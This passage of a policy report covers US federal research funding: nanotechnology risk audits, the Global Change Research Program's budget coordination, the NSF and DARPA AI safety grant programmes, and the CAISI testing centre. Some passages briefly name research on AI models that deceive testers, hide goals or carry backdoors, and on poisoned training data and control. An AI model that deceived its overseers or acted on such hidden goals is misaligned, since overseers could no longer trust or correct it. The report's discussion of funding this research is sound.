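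Marburger had a point about the working group, whose members could discuss individual projects without relying on the totals. But members of Congress saw mainly the totals, and about 30% of the EHS money NSF reported for 2006 went to projects that GAO rejected as EHS research. OSTP promised to discuss the matter with agencies but issued no new instructions, according to GAO's record of the recommendation. By 2010 the doubtful share of NSF's EHS money had risen to 37%.

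GAO's 2012 recommendations were more ambitious. GAO wanted agencies to set targets and deadlines for meeting the research needs in the NNI's strategy, and to estimate what the research would cost. In June 2016, an NNI official told GAO that the NNI had no cost estimates and had published no targets beyond those in existing plans. GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented.

The coordination office had already explained that it did not estimate costs because it did not control the agencies' money. This is a weak reason. An estimate would still have been useful, because without one nobody could tell whether $90 million a year was nearly enough to answer the main questions about risk or only a small part of what was needed.

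Some environmental and industry groups wanted to give the NNI its own budget and the power to order research and move environmental, health and safety (EHS) money between agencies. In 2008 GAO replied that this would be difficult because Congress funds research through more than 20 agencies. Agency officials also preferred to agree on priorities together, since each agency had its own expertise. These are serious practical objections, but they do not show that the existing system funded the most important research.

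### The NNI today

Outside reviewers have generally approved of the NNI's coordination. The National Academies concluded in 2006 that it had led to new joint research and improved communication within agencies. At NSF, for example, a division that liked a proposal but could not afford it now often passed it to another division. The reviewers said they lacked the means to assess all the science, and they had no way to observe what agencies would have funded without the NNI. A 2009 review found that the EHS strategy had no measures of research progress, and GAO identified the same problem three years later.

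The latest review, the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025), deals mostly with equipment, facilities and the people who run them. Its sponsors, NSF and the coordination office, had asked for this emphasis. The review calls on Congress to renew the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and on the coordination office to estimate the cost of keeping the facilities up to date, much like the estimate GAO had requested for EHS research. None of its six main recommendations is about risks.

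The NNI was still considering this advice in April 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). President Trump requested $1.45 billion for fiscal 2026, about a third less than the record $2.2 billion in the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*. The council now presents nanotechnology largely as a foundation for other priorities, including AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. A project on better computer chips could therefore appear in both the NNI and NITRD crosscuts, and adding the two totals would count it twice.

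The NNI still has a goal of developing nanotechnology responsibly, and "responsible development" is one of its five current spending categories. None of the five is for EHS research alone, so an auditor who wanted to extend GAO's comparison to the present would have to start again from the agencies' lists of projects.

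## USGCRP: joint budget review and its decline

In its first years the US Global Change Research Program had more influence over agencies' budget requests than NITRD or the NNI did. A committee of senior officials, supported by the President's budget office, gave agencies guidance before they wrote their requests. This influence faded after the early 1990s. For more than two decades afterwards, outside reviewers pointed to the same gap in the research, which the agencies never fully closed. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the contract that paid for most of the programme's staff.

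### Guidance before the requests

Congress first tried a weaker arrangement, a 1978 law that created a National Climate Program Office but let agencies write their budget requests without consulting one another, which they often did. The National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, criticised this in 1986. The Reagan administration later started a joint initiative on global environmental change, and Congress wrote it into law in the Global Change Research Act of 1990.

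The act assigned coordination to a committee of high-ranking agency officials. Where possible, each member was to be the head of the part of their agency that did the relevant work. Every year the committee had to guide agencies in preparing their budget requests for global change research.

The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) describes how the joint budget review worked. The directors of OMB and OSTP jointly issued "terms of reference" several months before work on the President's budget began. These covered every part of the budget submissions and set out what OMB, OSTP, the agencies and the committee each had to do. The agencies then wrote their requests and identified which items belonged to the programme. Congress received the combined plan and budget, called *Our Changing Planet*, in early February, alongside the President's budget.

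The NITRD and NNI tables mostly record what agencies have already decided, but guidance issued before agencies submit their budget requests can affect those decisions. Suppose NASA planned a satellite to measure the colour of the oceans, while the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) planned to retire the ships whose measurements scientists would need to calibrate it. Each plan could look sensible to the budget examiner who handled that agency. Officials who saw both requests together would notice that the satellite's data would be much less useful without the ships, and could ask NOAA to keep one.

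It is harder to establish how binding the guidance was. The act called it "general guidance" and gave the committee no power to reject a request. OMB did have that power, so an agency that ignored terms signed by OMB's director risked having its request rejected. The National Research Council thought the process carried more direct responsibility for the programme's content and budget than earlier arrangements had, but it gave no example of the committee cutting a project or moving money between agencies. Congress could also change any request, and its subcommittees still voted on each agency's money separately. The guidance therefore probably had a strong effect on what agencies requested and much less on what they received.

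Spending seems to have risen quickly in these years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) shows reported spending growing from $1.0 billion in 1990 to $2.3 billion in 2000, adjusted for inflation. NASA accounted for 65% of the increase. Agencies that had reported nothing in 1990 accounted for only 6%, so nearly all of the growth came from agencies already in the count. GAO's *Climate Change* (2005) found that funding for climate science rose only 9% after inflation between 1993 and 2004, so most of the growth probably came before 1993.

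That timing is consistent with joint review bringing in new money, but satellites may be a simpler explanation. NASA had been planning its Earth Observing System, a series of research satellites, since the 1980s, and Congress approved its start in October 1990. The starting figure is also in dispute. The National Research Council puts 1990 funding at $2.2 billion in 2008 dollars, which would mean the programme shrank over its first two decades.

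### How the guidance lost its force

President Clinton disbanded the committee named in the act and gave its work to a subcommittee of the new National Science and Technology Council. In 2000 the legal requirement for an annual spending report to Congress expired, although the programme kept publishing one, according to GAO's *Climate Change* (2018). In 2002 President George W. Bush merged the programme with his own climate initiative and renamed it the Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), a name it kept until 2008. He added cabinet-level oversight and a director, who had no control over the agencies' money.

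The committee was still legally required to issue budget guidance. In 2010, the National Research Council wrote that the 1990 act still provided most of the authority needed for an integrated programme. Officials had changed how they used that authority. The council concluded that the programme worked only when senior people at OMB, OSTP and the agencies took part, and it is easier to require meetings by law than to make a budget director care about them. Congress had also pushed harder at the beginning, when the House Science Committee held many hearings to check that agencies were complying.

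### Why late memos miss the budget

Another advantage of the terms of reference was that they came early. Agencies usually start planning a budget in the spring, about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. Programme managers propose projects, their superiors choose among them, and the agency sends its request to OMB in September. OMB staff review it during the autumn and tell the agency their decisions around the end of November. The President's budget is due in early February.

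The White House's annual priorities memo usually comes out in August, after agencies have made most of their choices. A manager can still use it to defend an at-risk project. But starting a new programme at that point means taking money from a colleague whose plans the agency has already approved, and after September it means asking OMB to reopen the request. Describing planned work in the memo's language is much easier, so late memos encourage relabelling.

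This happened at a bad time for AI safety. The memo for fiscal 2027, which emphasised several safety subjects, came out in late September 2025, when agencies would normally have finished their requests. Agencies could still have acted on it in the following year's budget, but by then the next memo had dropped those subjects.

### A director without a budget

The programme ran for more than 15 years before anyone formally evaluated its progress. The National Research Council published that evaluation, *Evaluating Progress of the U.S. CCSP*, in 2007 at the request of the programme's director. The reviewers had hoped to use 24 measures, including how the programme managed its work and money, but could not because detailed budget information was not readily available, even to the agencies. Instead they scored progress on 33 research questions against five kinds of result, ranging from better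 data to better decisions, and relied mainly on their own knowledge of the field.

Physical climate science was doing well. Scientists had documented recent warming, separated much of the human influence from natural changes and improved their global models. But work that would help cities and farmers prepare for climate change was moving slowly. The programme had promised 21 reports summarising the science for decision makers and had published only two.

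The reviewers called the separation of leadership from budget authority a "serious obstacle". A central office with fewer than nine full-time staff supported the coordination of about $1.7 billion a year in research at 13 agencies. Neither the director nor the agencies' senior representatives could allocate money across agencies or set priorities among them. Members of the working groups often had little say even over their own agency's budget, so they could agree on a research direction but be unable to fund it. The reviewers concluded that progress was most likely when the programme's priorities happened to match an agency's.

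An agency could cancel a satellite sensor that researchers across the USGCRP relied on, and the programme's director could only argue against it. Agencies had cancelled or seriously delayed several planned sensors, and older ground networks, including river gauges, were deteriorating for lack of money. The National Research Council considered the loss of satellite sensors perhaps the greatest threat to the programme's future.

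### The missing research on people

The reviewers also found a large gap in research on "human dimensions", which covers how people change the environment, how those changes affect them and how they respond. A researcher in this field might ask why farmers ignore a drought forecast, or which families cannot leave a flooded town. The National Academies had called such work essential in 1992 and proposed a research agenda for it. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, concluded that research on adapting to climate change was lacking.

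The next table gives the programme's research budget for fiscal 2006, in millions of dollars. NASA's spending on satellites is separate.

| Subject | Research | NASA satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Climate variability and change | 286.9 | 136.9 |
| Atmospheric composition | 170.1 | 62.9 |
| Water cycle | 137.9 | 119.4 |
| Ecosystems | 115.8 | 49.0 |
| Carbon cycle | 113.2 | 89.4 |
| Land use and land cover | 32.5 | 42.7 |
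| Human contributions and responses, as reported | 147.6 | 0 |
| Human dimensions research, as reviewers estimated it | 25 to 30 | 0 |

Nearly 15% of the $1,003.9 million total was reported as research on people. The National Research Council found that $62.8 million of this was for NASA programmes that supplied information to decision makers. Another $57.2 million was for NIH research on the health effects of ultraviolet light. That left $27.6 million, about a fifth of the reported amount, for research on people.

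Some of the NASA money was in the category because the Climate Change Science Program had reclassified it. In notes to its fiscal 2007 budget, the Program said it had not previously assigned NASA's applied science and education programmes to any of these subjects, but now put them under human contributions and responses. Reported spending on research about people could therefore rise without any new studies of human behaviour.

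The reviewers' own estimate is rough. The National Research Council's *Supplemental Information on Human Contributions and Responses* explains that the reviewers asked nine agencies for a list of projects and costs. Every agency found this difficult, because officials disagreed about what belonged in the field and their accounting systems could not separate out spending on it. NSF estimated $8 million, NOAA $6.6 million, the Energy Department $3 million and the US Geological Survey $1.6 million. The Environmental Protection Agency could give only a range of $1 million to $10 million. Two other agencies each put their spending at $1 million or less, and NASA's was zero.

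The amounts in these answers total about $20 million to $31 million. NSF also spent about $9 million on studies of people and nature that did not focus on climate. Including that money would raise the upper figure to about $40 million, still only 4% of the research budget.

The reviewers judged the results of the social research to be far behind those in physical climate science. They thought the programme could not determine how climate change would affect society because it had not combined the two fields. Their judgement is better evidence of neglect than the small budget, since interviewing farmers costs less than measuring the atmosphere. Land-use research had only slightly more money, although it also benefited from $42.7 million of NASA satellites.

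In 2009 the National Academies' *Restructuring Federal Climate Research* called human dimensions the biggest gap in the programme and found that its share of the research budget had never exceeded 3%. Closing the gap would have cost little compared with the whole programme's budget, then about $1.8 billion a year. The reviewers thought agencies could shift a few tens of millions of dollars without serious damage elsewhere, and doubling the 2006 estimate of spending on human dimensions would have taken less than 2% of the total.

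Someone would still have had to decide what to cut, and everyone avoided that. The reviewers wanted to find successful projects that were nearly finished, so that their money could fund new work, but the published budgets grouped too many projects together to pick these out. They then listed six top priorities of their own and described all six as necessary. A coordinator who cannot move money has little reason to propose a cut, since it would offend an agency and free no funds.

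It is fairly clear that officials knew about this gap and that coordination failed to close it, at least until 2009. The subject had its own budget category, a working group with members from eight agencies, and an advisory committee of outside scientists. The programme lacked power, but it also mattered that few social scientists held senior posts in the agencies and that the research community was too small to lobby well. A sudden increase in funding might have produced weak projects at first. But these problems were partly the result of low funding, because a field that gets 3% of the money for many years is likely to stay small.

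The agencies behaved much like those in the three-agency illustration. Many had some use for the research, but none treated it as its main job. Alignment theory is in a similar position, except that climate officials had at least included the neglected subject in their plans.

### What coordination achieved

The National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017) gives the most favourable account, crediting the programme with progress in satellite observations, climate models, carbon research and social science.

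Research on carbon is the most convincing example. Carbon moves between the air, forests, soil and oceans, and no agency studies all of them. The programme formed a working group in 1998 and asked scientists for a national research plan, which they delivered the following year. Twelve agencies and departments eventually took part. They organised joint field campaigns in which researchers measured the same processes from the ground, aircraft and satellites. No agency could probably have done this alone, though each already had a reason to pay for its own part.

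Climate modelling is a useful test of the case for having many funders. Other countries concentrated their modelling, while American agencies paid for several centres that worked largely independently. Scientists could therefore compare different techniques, as Landau would have wanted. By the late 1990s, however, many people thought American models were falling behind.

Agencies kept the separate centres and improved the links between them. NSF began working to connect small modelling groups with two large centres, and NASA paid for shared software that let scientists reuse one another's components. The programme set up a working group on modelling in 2011, and the leading centres began meeting yearly in 2015. Coordination helped without forcing everyone to use one method, but the regular meetings began more than 15 years after the problem became obvious.

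The National Academies were more positive about the programme's social science than the 2007 reviewers were. They credited the programme with coordinating the creation of NSF centres that study decision-making under uncertainty. They also described regional centres at three departments, including one that helped Michigan health officials plan for heat waves. But most agencies still had very few social scientists, and basic research on how people cause and respond to environmental change remained a challenge. The review gives no spending figure, so it is unclear whether the share ever rose much above 3%.

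The National Academies set out to describe the programme's accomplishments and chose examples that showed them. They acknowledged that the benefits of coordination were hard to measure and that nobody had fully documented the informal relationships between agencies. It is hard to tell, for example, how much the programme contributed to NASA's satellites, because it made them a priority but NASA had begun planning them before the programme existed.

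### How much of the climate money was new

GAO has audited federal climate spending several times. Its audits cover OMB's count, which includes clean energy technology and foreign aid as well as the research USGCRP coordinates.

For GAO's 2005 audit, staff compared OMB's reports from different years and asked officials to explain the changes. The table shows the amounts OMB reported, in millions of dollars.

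| Category | 1993 | 2004 | Growth | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 845 | 2,868 | 239% | 143% |
| Science | 1,306 | 1,976 | 51% | 9% |
| International assistance | 201 | 252 | 25% | −10% |
| Total | 2,352 | 5,090 | 116% | 55% |

Technology funding rose by $918 million in 2003, its largest increase. About 47% of that came from budget accounts that OMB had not included before. The rest came from increases in two Energy Department accounts. The one for nuclear energy rose from $32 million to $257 million, and the one for fusion, hydrogen and carbon storage research rose from $35 million to $298 million.

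In the same report, OMB had widened the definitions of some accounts without saying how. Its officials told GAO that the Bush administration considered nuclear programmes part of its climate work, which the Clinton administration had not. Some of the $918 million may have paid for new research, but nobody could tell how much from OMB's reports.

The science totals were more reliable, and OMB's figures mostly agreed with the programme's own. But between 1993 and 2004 the programme used seven different methods to break down its science spending and did not explain how they related to one another. Members of Congress therefore could not have found out whether spending on one subject had grown over the whole period.

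In 2011 GAO reported that agencies interpreted the rules for defining and reporting climate funding inconsistently. It also found that the funding was not aligned with strategic priorities, because the government had no coherent overall approach. GAO recommended that the White House set clear priorities for all federal climate work, but the White House had not done so six years later.

For its 2018 audit, GAO instead read the budget justifications of six agencies, which accounted for most of the reported money, and sorted 533 programmes by purpose. Only 18 had climate change as their main purpose. The agencies had requested $632 million for these in fiscal 2017, about 6% of the $11.4 billion in climate funding that OMB reported for the six agencies. Of the other 515 programmes, 331 were mainly for clean energy, which agencies also supported to cut energy costs or reduce oil imports. Another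 137 were for scientific research with several uses, such as weather forecasting.

The other 94% was not necessarily mislabelled. Climate scientists depend on weather data, and NSF funds a great deal of climate research even though none of its programmes met GAO's test. OMB's figures could also be too low in places. For example, an agency that builds a sea wall higher because it expects the sea to rise may never record the extra cost as climate spending.

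Between fiscal 2010 and 2017, OMB's climate total rose by 50%, or 34% after inflation. Funding for the 18 dedicated programmes rose by 18%, or about 5% after inflation, and they accounted for only $95 million of the $4.4 billion increase. In GAO's audits of nanotechnology risk research, by contrast, spending grew just as fast when the doubtful projects were excluded. OMB's total is therefore a poor guide to how much agencies added for research mainly about the climate, though they may have put much more money into clean energy in these years.

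The programme's own crosscut has a similar problem. Its total rose from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2020 to $3.7 billion in 2021, in 2023 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSF's figure rose from $267 million to $709 million, and the Interior Department's from $41 million to $222 million. NSF is unlikely to have nearly tripled its global change research in one year, so it probably began to count more of its existing grants.

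### A legal duty without its own money

In fiscal 2020 the programme's coordination office had a budget of $8.1 million, about 0.3% of the research funding that agencies reported. By August 2022 it had three employees on loan from agencies and 25 contractors. The contractors worked under a NASA contract with the consulting firm ICF, so nearly all the staff who organised the programme's joint work depended on that contract.

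The Trump administration cancelled that contract in April 2025, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Later that month it dismissed everyone writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, the programme's main report on how climate change is affecting the country. Federal employees who worked on the programme lost their jobs or moved to other work. In June the website still carried a notice that the programme's operations and structure were under review, and by July 2 the site was offline.

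The 1990 act still requires an assessment at least every four years. The last one came out in 2023, so the next is due in 2027. The administration could appoint new authors and meet the deadline with a very different report.

The assessment could also miss its deadline, as has happened before. The first assessment came out in 2000 and the second in 2009. In 2007 a federal court ruled that the delay broke the law and ordered the Bush administration to comply. The duty was therefore enforceable, but the second assessment still came about five years late.

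The National Academies noted that funding for the first assessment was outside the normal budget process, which limited some agencies' participation. An agency that paid for a chapter had less to spend on its own research, and no official had to explain to Congress why a shared report was late. The research itself was safer because Congress funded the agencies directly, so cancelling the contract did not by itself stop any NSF grants or NASA satellites.

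A second report had even less protection because no law required it, so nobody could sue to have it finished. In 2022 President Biden ordered the programme to assess the condition of the country's land, water and wildlife. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, shortly before a draft was due, and work stopped. Some of the scientists said they wanted to publish their findings independently.

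The 1990 act therefore gives supporters of the climate assessment a deadline and grounds for a lawsuit, but it does not fund the report. A set-aside would have made the assessment harder to stop, because officials who cancelled the contract and dismissed the authors would still have had to spend the money on another version or justify withholding it.

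## Programmes that several funders run together

In a joint programme, several funders pay for one competition. They agree on a single call for proposals, list of topics and selection process, and they commit money before anyone applies. A budget crosscut, by contrast, adds up projects that agencies have already chosen separately. It can reveal that a topic has no funding, but it doesn't provide any. The United States has had at least two joint programmes for AI safety research. NSF began Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two philanthropies in 2023 and launched AI Forge with DARPA in 2026.

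### How sharing the cost changes the decision

In the invented example, none of the three agencies funded the shared topic. Each counted only a tenth of the topic's value, so another million dollars spent on it was worth 1.2 to the agency, compared with 2.0 if spent on the agency's own mission.

Suppose the agencies now agree to split the cost of a joint call equally. For every $1 million an agency contributes, the shared topic gets $3 million, which the agency values at about 3.6. All three would rather join than spend that money on their own missions. They would keep raising the call's budget until it reached about $6.7 million, or $2.2 million each, and the total value of their research would rise from 198 to 245. A merger would have the same effect, but with a joint call each agency keeps control of the rest of its budget.

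If each agency counted a third of the topic's value as its own, sharing the cost would raise spending on it from $8.2 million to $30 million, the amount a central planner would choose. A charity could also persuade a single agency to start by matching its spending dollar for dollar, which would raise the value of the first million dollars from 1.2 to about 2.4.

A joint programme can add less research than its budget suggests, because an agency could cover its share with grants it already planned to make. Joint calls for proposals also take time to arrange, because the funders have to agree on who reviews the proposals and whose rules apply. NSF and its philanthropic partners negotiated for about a year before they announced the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

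### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grant maker long interested in the risks of AI, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They planned to spend $20 million on the safety of "learning-enabled" systems, which are machines or software that use machine learning. Researchers could propose work on topics such as making models more transparent or detecting unusual inputs.

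NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising a system's performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. Without that rule, an engineer already working on road sign recognition could have asked for money to continue, arguing that a car that recognises more signs is safer.

The first $10.9 million went to eleven projects, which NSF describes briefly in its announcement. Most concerned machines that act in the physical world, or methods for controlling them. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to create rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software. A Princeton team proposed a monitor that intervenes when a robot is about to do something unsafe. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to work on electric power systems.

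Only two projects were mainly about generative AI. UCLA and the University of Illinois would develop ways to test these systems and keep them within safety limits. Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurances that generative AI would keep to its intended behaviour in both the near and the long term. The Harvard project was the closest to alignment theory, although proving that a safeguard works is different from explaining why training gave a model a particular goal. NSF's descriptions do not mention models that deceive their testers.

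Timing probably explains some of this. NSF published the call a few months after ChatGPT came out, when far more professors had worked on the safety of robots than of language models.

The second round had about $9 million if the partners kept to their plan. Proposals were due in January 2024, and NSF has not invited any since, so the competition ended after two rounds, though some of the projects may still be running. A professor who hired a doctoral student in 2024 to work on one of its topics would probably have needed other funding before the student graduated.

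### How AI Forge chooses projects

Before the first AI Forge competition, DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), to find out which universities were interested. Universities had three weeks in June to send one response each, approved by a senior official. DARPA asked what research they could do and whether they could sign a government subcontract within 30 days. It received nearly 130 responses.

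Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. Universities that have joined the programme's forum send Riverside five-page summaries of their ideas. The governing council reads the submissions, invites some teams to a "Pitch Day", and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The team has 12 months to do the research and must then demonstrate its results to the council, according to GovSignals.

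In June DARPA expected to make several AI Forge awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more. It later capped first-round projects at $1.5 million each, including overhead, with cloud computing budgeted separately. DARPA's AI Forge page gives neither a total budget nor each agency's contribution. Six awards at the cap would cost $9 million, less than the total awarded in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. AI Forge's first round had closed by August 2026, when the programme's website still listed no active projects.

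### The fifteen challenges

In the first round, DARPA set five challenges in each of its three themes. The table covers interpretability and robustness.

| Theme | Challenge |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the mechanisms inside a model that cause its decisions, and predict how they will behave under stress |
| Interpretability | Trace a failure that built up over many steps, without access to the inside of the model |
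| Interpretability | Explain models automatically without producing explanations that are fluent but false |
| Interpretability | Show how an agent sets goals, makes plans and uses tools |
| Interpretability | Judge an AI system's scientific work when it is beyond human expertise |
| Robustness | Limit the damage from malicious training data that nobody can find |
| Robustness | Defend against attackers, including AI systems, that probe for weaknesses and adapt |
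| Robustness | Keep a group of agents working when an enemy has taken over some of them |
| Robustness | Protect systems that go on learning while in use |
| Robustness | Develop tests of robustness that officials can rely on for certification |

The five control challenges are about keeping AI systems acting as their operators intend, and checking that they do, as the systems become more capable and independent.

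Slow failures, for example, are hard to trace. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts misreads a delivery note in March, and a base runs out of engines in June. Investigators could replay the agent's work, changing one message at a time, to see whether the shortage disappears. But the agent may have handled thousands of messages over those three months, and the cause could be a combination of several. If the agent runs on a company's closed model, the investigators cannot look inside it. DARPA wants tools that keep reliable records while the agent works and can later test possible causes.

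DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. For the second round it cut the number of challenges from fifteen to nine and added a fourth theme, assurance, which covers checking difficult results and deciding whether a system still deserves trust as conditions change. Malicious training data and systems that keep learning no longer have their own challenges in the list GovSignals published, although a team could probably fit either subject under a broader heading.

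Revising the list of topics often makes sense in a field that changes this fast, but it makes careers hard to plan. Rejected teams may apply again only if their idea fits the new list. A researcher who spent the summer preparing a proposal on continual learning could find in the autumn that it had become a small part of another topic.

### What a national security purpose leaves out

DARPA justifies the programme by the needs of military and intelligence users, whose AI systems may have to act in life-or-death situations and faster than people can supervise them. Meeting these needs involves a lot of general safety research. A hospital that rents a closed model would also benefit from a way to trace slow failures, and every company that trains on internet data has reason to worry about malicious files. DARPA also wants winners to release their work under open-source licences so that outsiders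 can use it.

The purpose has more effect on which questions researchers can ask. DARPA holds, in its challenge on systems that keep learning, that the military benefits outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make such systems secure. A team could not easily use the grant to investigate whether the military should deploy them at all. The programme also rests on the hypothesis that its research will help industry and government adopt AI faster. A finding that some use of AI cannot be made safe would be valuable to the public but would not support that hypothesis.

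DARPA defines control as getting AI systems to carry out human intent reliably. This definition leaves out harm from systems that do exactly what a reckless or malicious operator wants. The list also has little on harm that chatbots might do to their users, or on AI in schools and courts. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals names, 11 are defence or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and CAISI. No department responsible for health, transport or energy takes part, although NSF's earlier programme covered self-driving cars and power systems.

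CAISI does not fill these gaps. Its evaluations of national security risks focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. Researchers who study the risk that a future model will hide its goals have a weaker case for the centre's attention, because that risk is hard to demonstrate.

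### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A joint call can offer money for a neglected question, but scientists still have to want to work on it. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* has the best evidence on how much money it takes to attract them. NIH regularly issues calls that reserve money, typically $2 million to $3 million, for research on a specific subject. Myers studied 453 of these calls and the scientists who might have answered them.

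To measure how far a call was from a scientist's usual work, Myers compared the wording of its research objectives with the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, explains that this method assumes people who use the same technical terms do similar science. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this similarity and on the money available, allowing for competition because a larger prize attracts more rivals and so reduces each applicant's chance of winning.

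The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity to the subject had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

In the 2018 version of the study, Myers estimated that it took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to shift subject by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change. These figures imply that the usual amount was about $330,000 a year and that the scientist would need about $1.33 million a year to move.

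In the 2018 version of the paper, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed research looked about the same as those of research that scientists proposed themselves. Myers was more optimistic about directed research in the published version, because the calls for it attracted more productive scientists.

It may take less money to get researchers to change subject in computer science. A biologist who switches may need new equipment and animals, while a computer scientist can often start with a laptop and rented computing power. AI Forge also offers access to the most advanced models, which many professors cannot get otherwise and might value more than money. But the study included no similar offer, so it can't be used to estimate how many people this one would attract.

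### When a call produces new research

If Myers's figures apply, a funder with $10 million a year for a safety question could support about 30 researchers who already work on it, or seven or eight who move to it from one standard deviation away. Assuming each researcher who moves starts a project that would not otherwise exist, funding the 30 specialists adds more research only if more than a quarter of them could not have carried out their projects without the money.

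In practice a funder cannot fully control which of these groups it funds, because both can answer the same call and the specialists are much more likely to. Targeted calls should therefore work best on questions that have capable specialists but too little money. Robustness has many specialists and several funders, so a new call could easily attract existing projects under new titles, much as chemists could rename their work as nanotechnology. Alignment theory has so few academic specialists that a funder would soon run out of them and have to pay the higher price of moving other researchers into the field.

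Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did not pay that price. Its first eleven projects received just under $1 million each on average, and six were shared between universities. Spread over three years, a common length for an NSF grant, that is about $330,000 a year, roughly the ordinary amount in Myers's estimate. Most winners may well have stayed close to their earlier work, as the many projects on robots and control suggest. But their projects were not necessarily renamed proposals, since a specialist in robot safety may have used the grant for experiments that no other funder would have supported.

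AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million for one year looks closer to the amount needed to get a scientist to change fields. However, the cap includes overhead, and prices have risen a good deal since 2009, when Myers's data end. A year is also a short time to learn a new field and produce a result. A scientist who gave up an established line of research for AI Forge would be relying on winning another grant soon afterwards.

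It takes more money to move established researchers to a new subject than graduate students, who have not yet built a career on one. AI Forge lets teams spend money on graduate students' stipends and tuition. A longer grant to a few students might therefore do more for a question like alignment theory than a large one-year award to a senior professor, although the results would take longer to appear.

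Funders could find out how much new research a call produced by following the applicants who narrowly lost. If most of them did the same project with other money, the winners probably would have too, and the call added little. If most dropped the idea, the call probably made the winning projects possible. NSF could do this now for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, since it has the rejected proposals and received the last of them nearly three years ago.

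### Researchers' objections

Some people in the alignment community worry that government grants for safety will also make AI more powerful. When NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, critics pointed out that its rule against ordinary performance work did not exclude projects that improved a model's awareness of its own situation, or tools for understanding models that would be more useful for improving them than for making them safe. A stricter rule would be hard to write, because almost any insight into how a model works could help its developers. NSF was already spending most of its AI money on research with other aims, so even an imperfect safety competition probably shifted the balance towards safety.

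Other researchers may not want to work for the military. DARPA classifies AI Forge projects as fundamental research, and its preference for open-source licences makes it harder for one department to keep the benefits to itself. Some alignment researchers, however, see military use as a reason to take part. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the programme's talks between government, universities and companies a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

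The eligibility rules are harder to defend on safety grounds. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead AI Forge projects, and other foreign researchers need approval to join the pitch. The main applicant must be a university, although independent nonprofits do a good deal of alignment research. These nonprofits might still take part as subcontractors if Riverside Research approves. The restrictions make more sense for secret work than for research the government wants everyone to be able to use.

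Researchers also have reason to ask how much influence AI companies will have. DARPA tells companies that joining will let them help shape the tools for checking the next generation of AI systems, and it reserved the right to show universities' responses to company representatives. A team that found deception in a popular model might have to present the result to a forum that includes the model's developer. DARPA says it needs the companies because they have the models and computing power for this research, which universities lack. Most academics would probably accept this arrangement if they could publish without a company's permission and knew who sat on the council that judged their work.

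## Giving the work to one institute

A government can give one institute responsibility for a safety question instead of persuading several agencies to share the cost. The United States and Britain each have such an institute, but only the British one has become a major source of grants for alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute leads a fund that has awarded more than £27 million, over three times the yearly budget of CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI mainly tests AI models for threats to national security because the US government asks it to. A single institute can therefore close a gap in research only if its government makes that research part of the institute's job and keeps it there.

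### What CAISI does

The Commerce Department set up the centre within NIST in 2023, and no law establishes it. It relies on NIST's general powers, including those in a section of the U.S. Code titled *Artificial intelligence*, which requires NIST's director to keep supporting the development of AI. A Commerce secretary can therefore change the centre's leaders and priorities without new legislation. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish the centre in law.

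NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing and joint research. The centre helps write voluntary standards, compares American AI with foreign rivals and checks foreign systems for backdoors. It also opposes foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave the centre five areas of focus. Two are about getting more people to use American AI, two are about security, and the fifth is tracking competition with China. A scientist at CAISI could probably justify an alignment project under security, but would have to show why it was more urgent than testing the next model.

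Companies choose whether to let CAISI test their models. By June 2026, CAISI had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated earlier agreements to match the Commerce secretary's instructions.

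CAISI's published evaluations include reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He said the DeepSeek evaluations had revealed significant security weaknesses, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible because open findings help other researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

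By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). However, NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the first reports of the ban. According to NIST, CAISI is also asking for comments on draft advice about measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with AI than without it. The public may still learn about Chinese models and testing methods, but much less about what the centre finds in American models.

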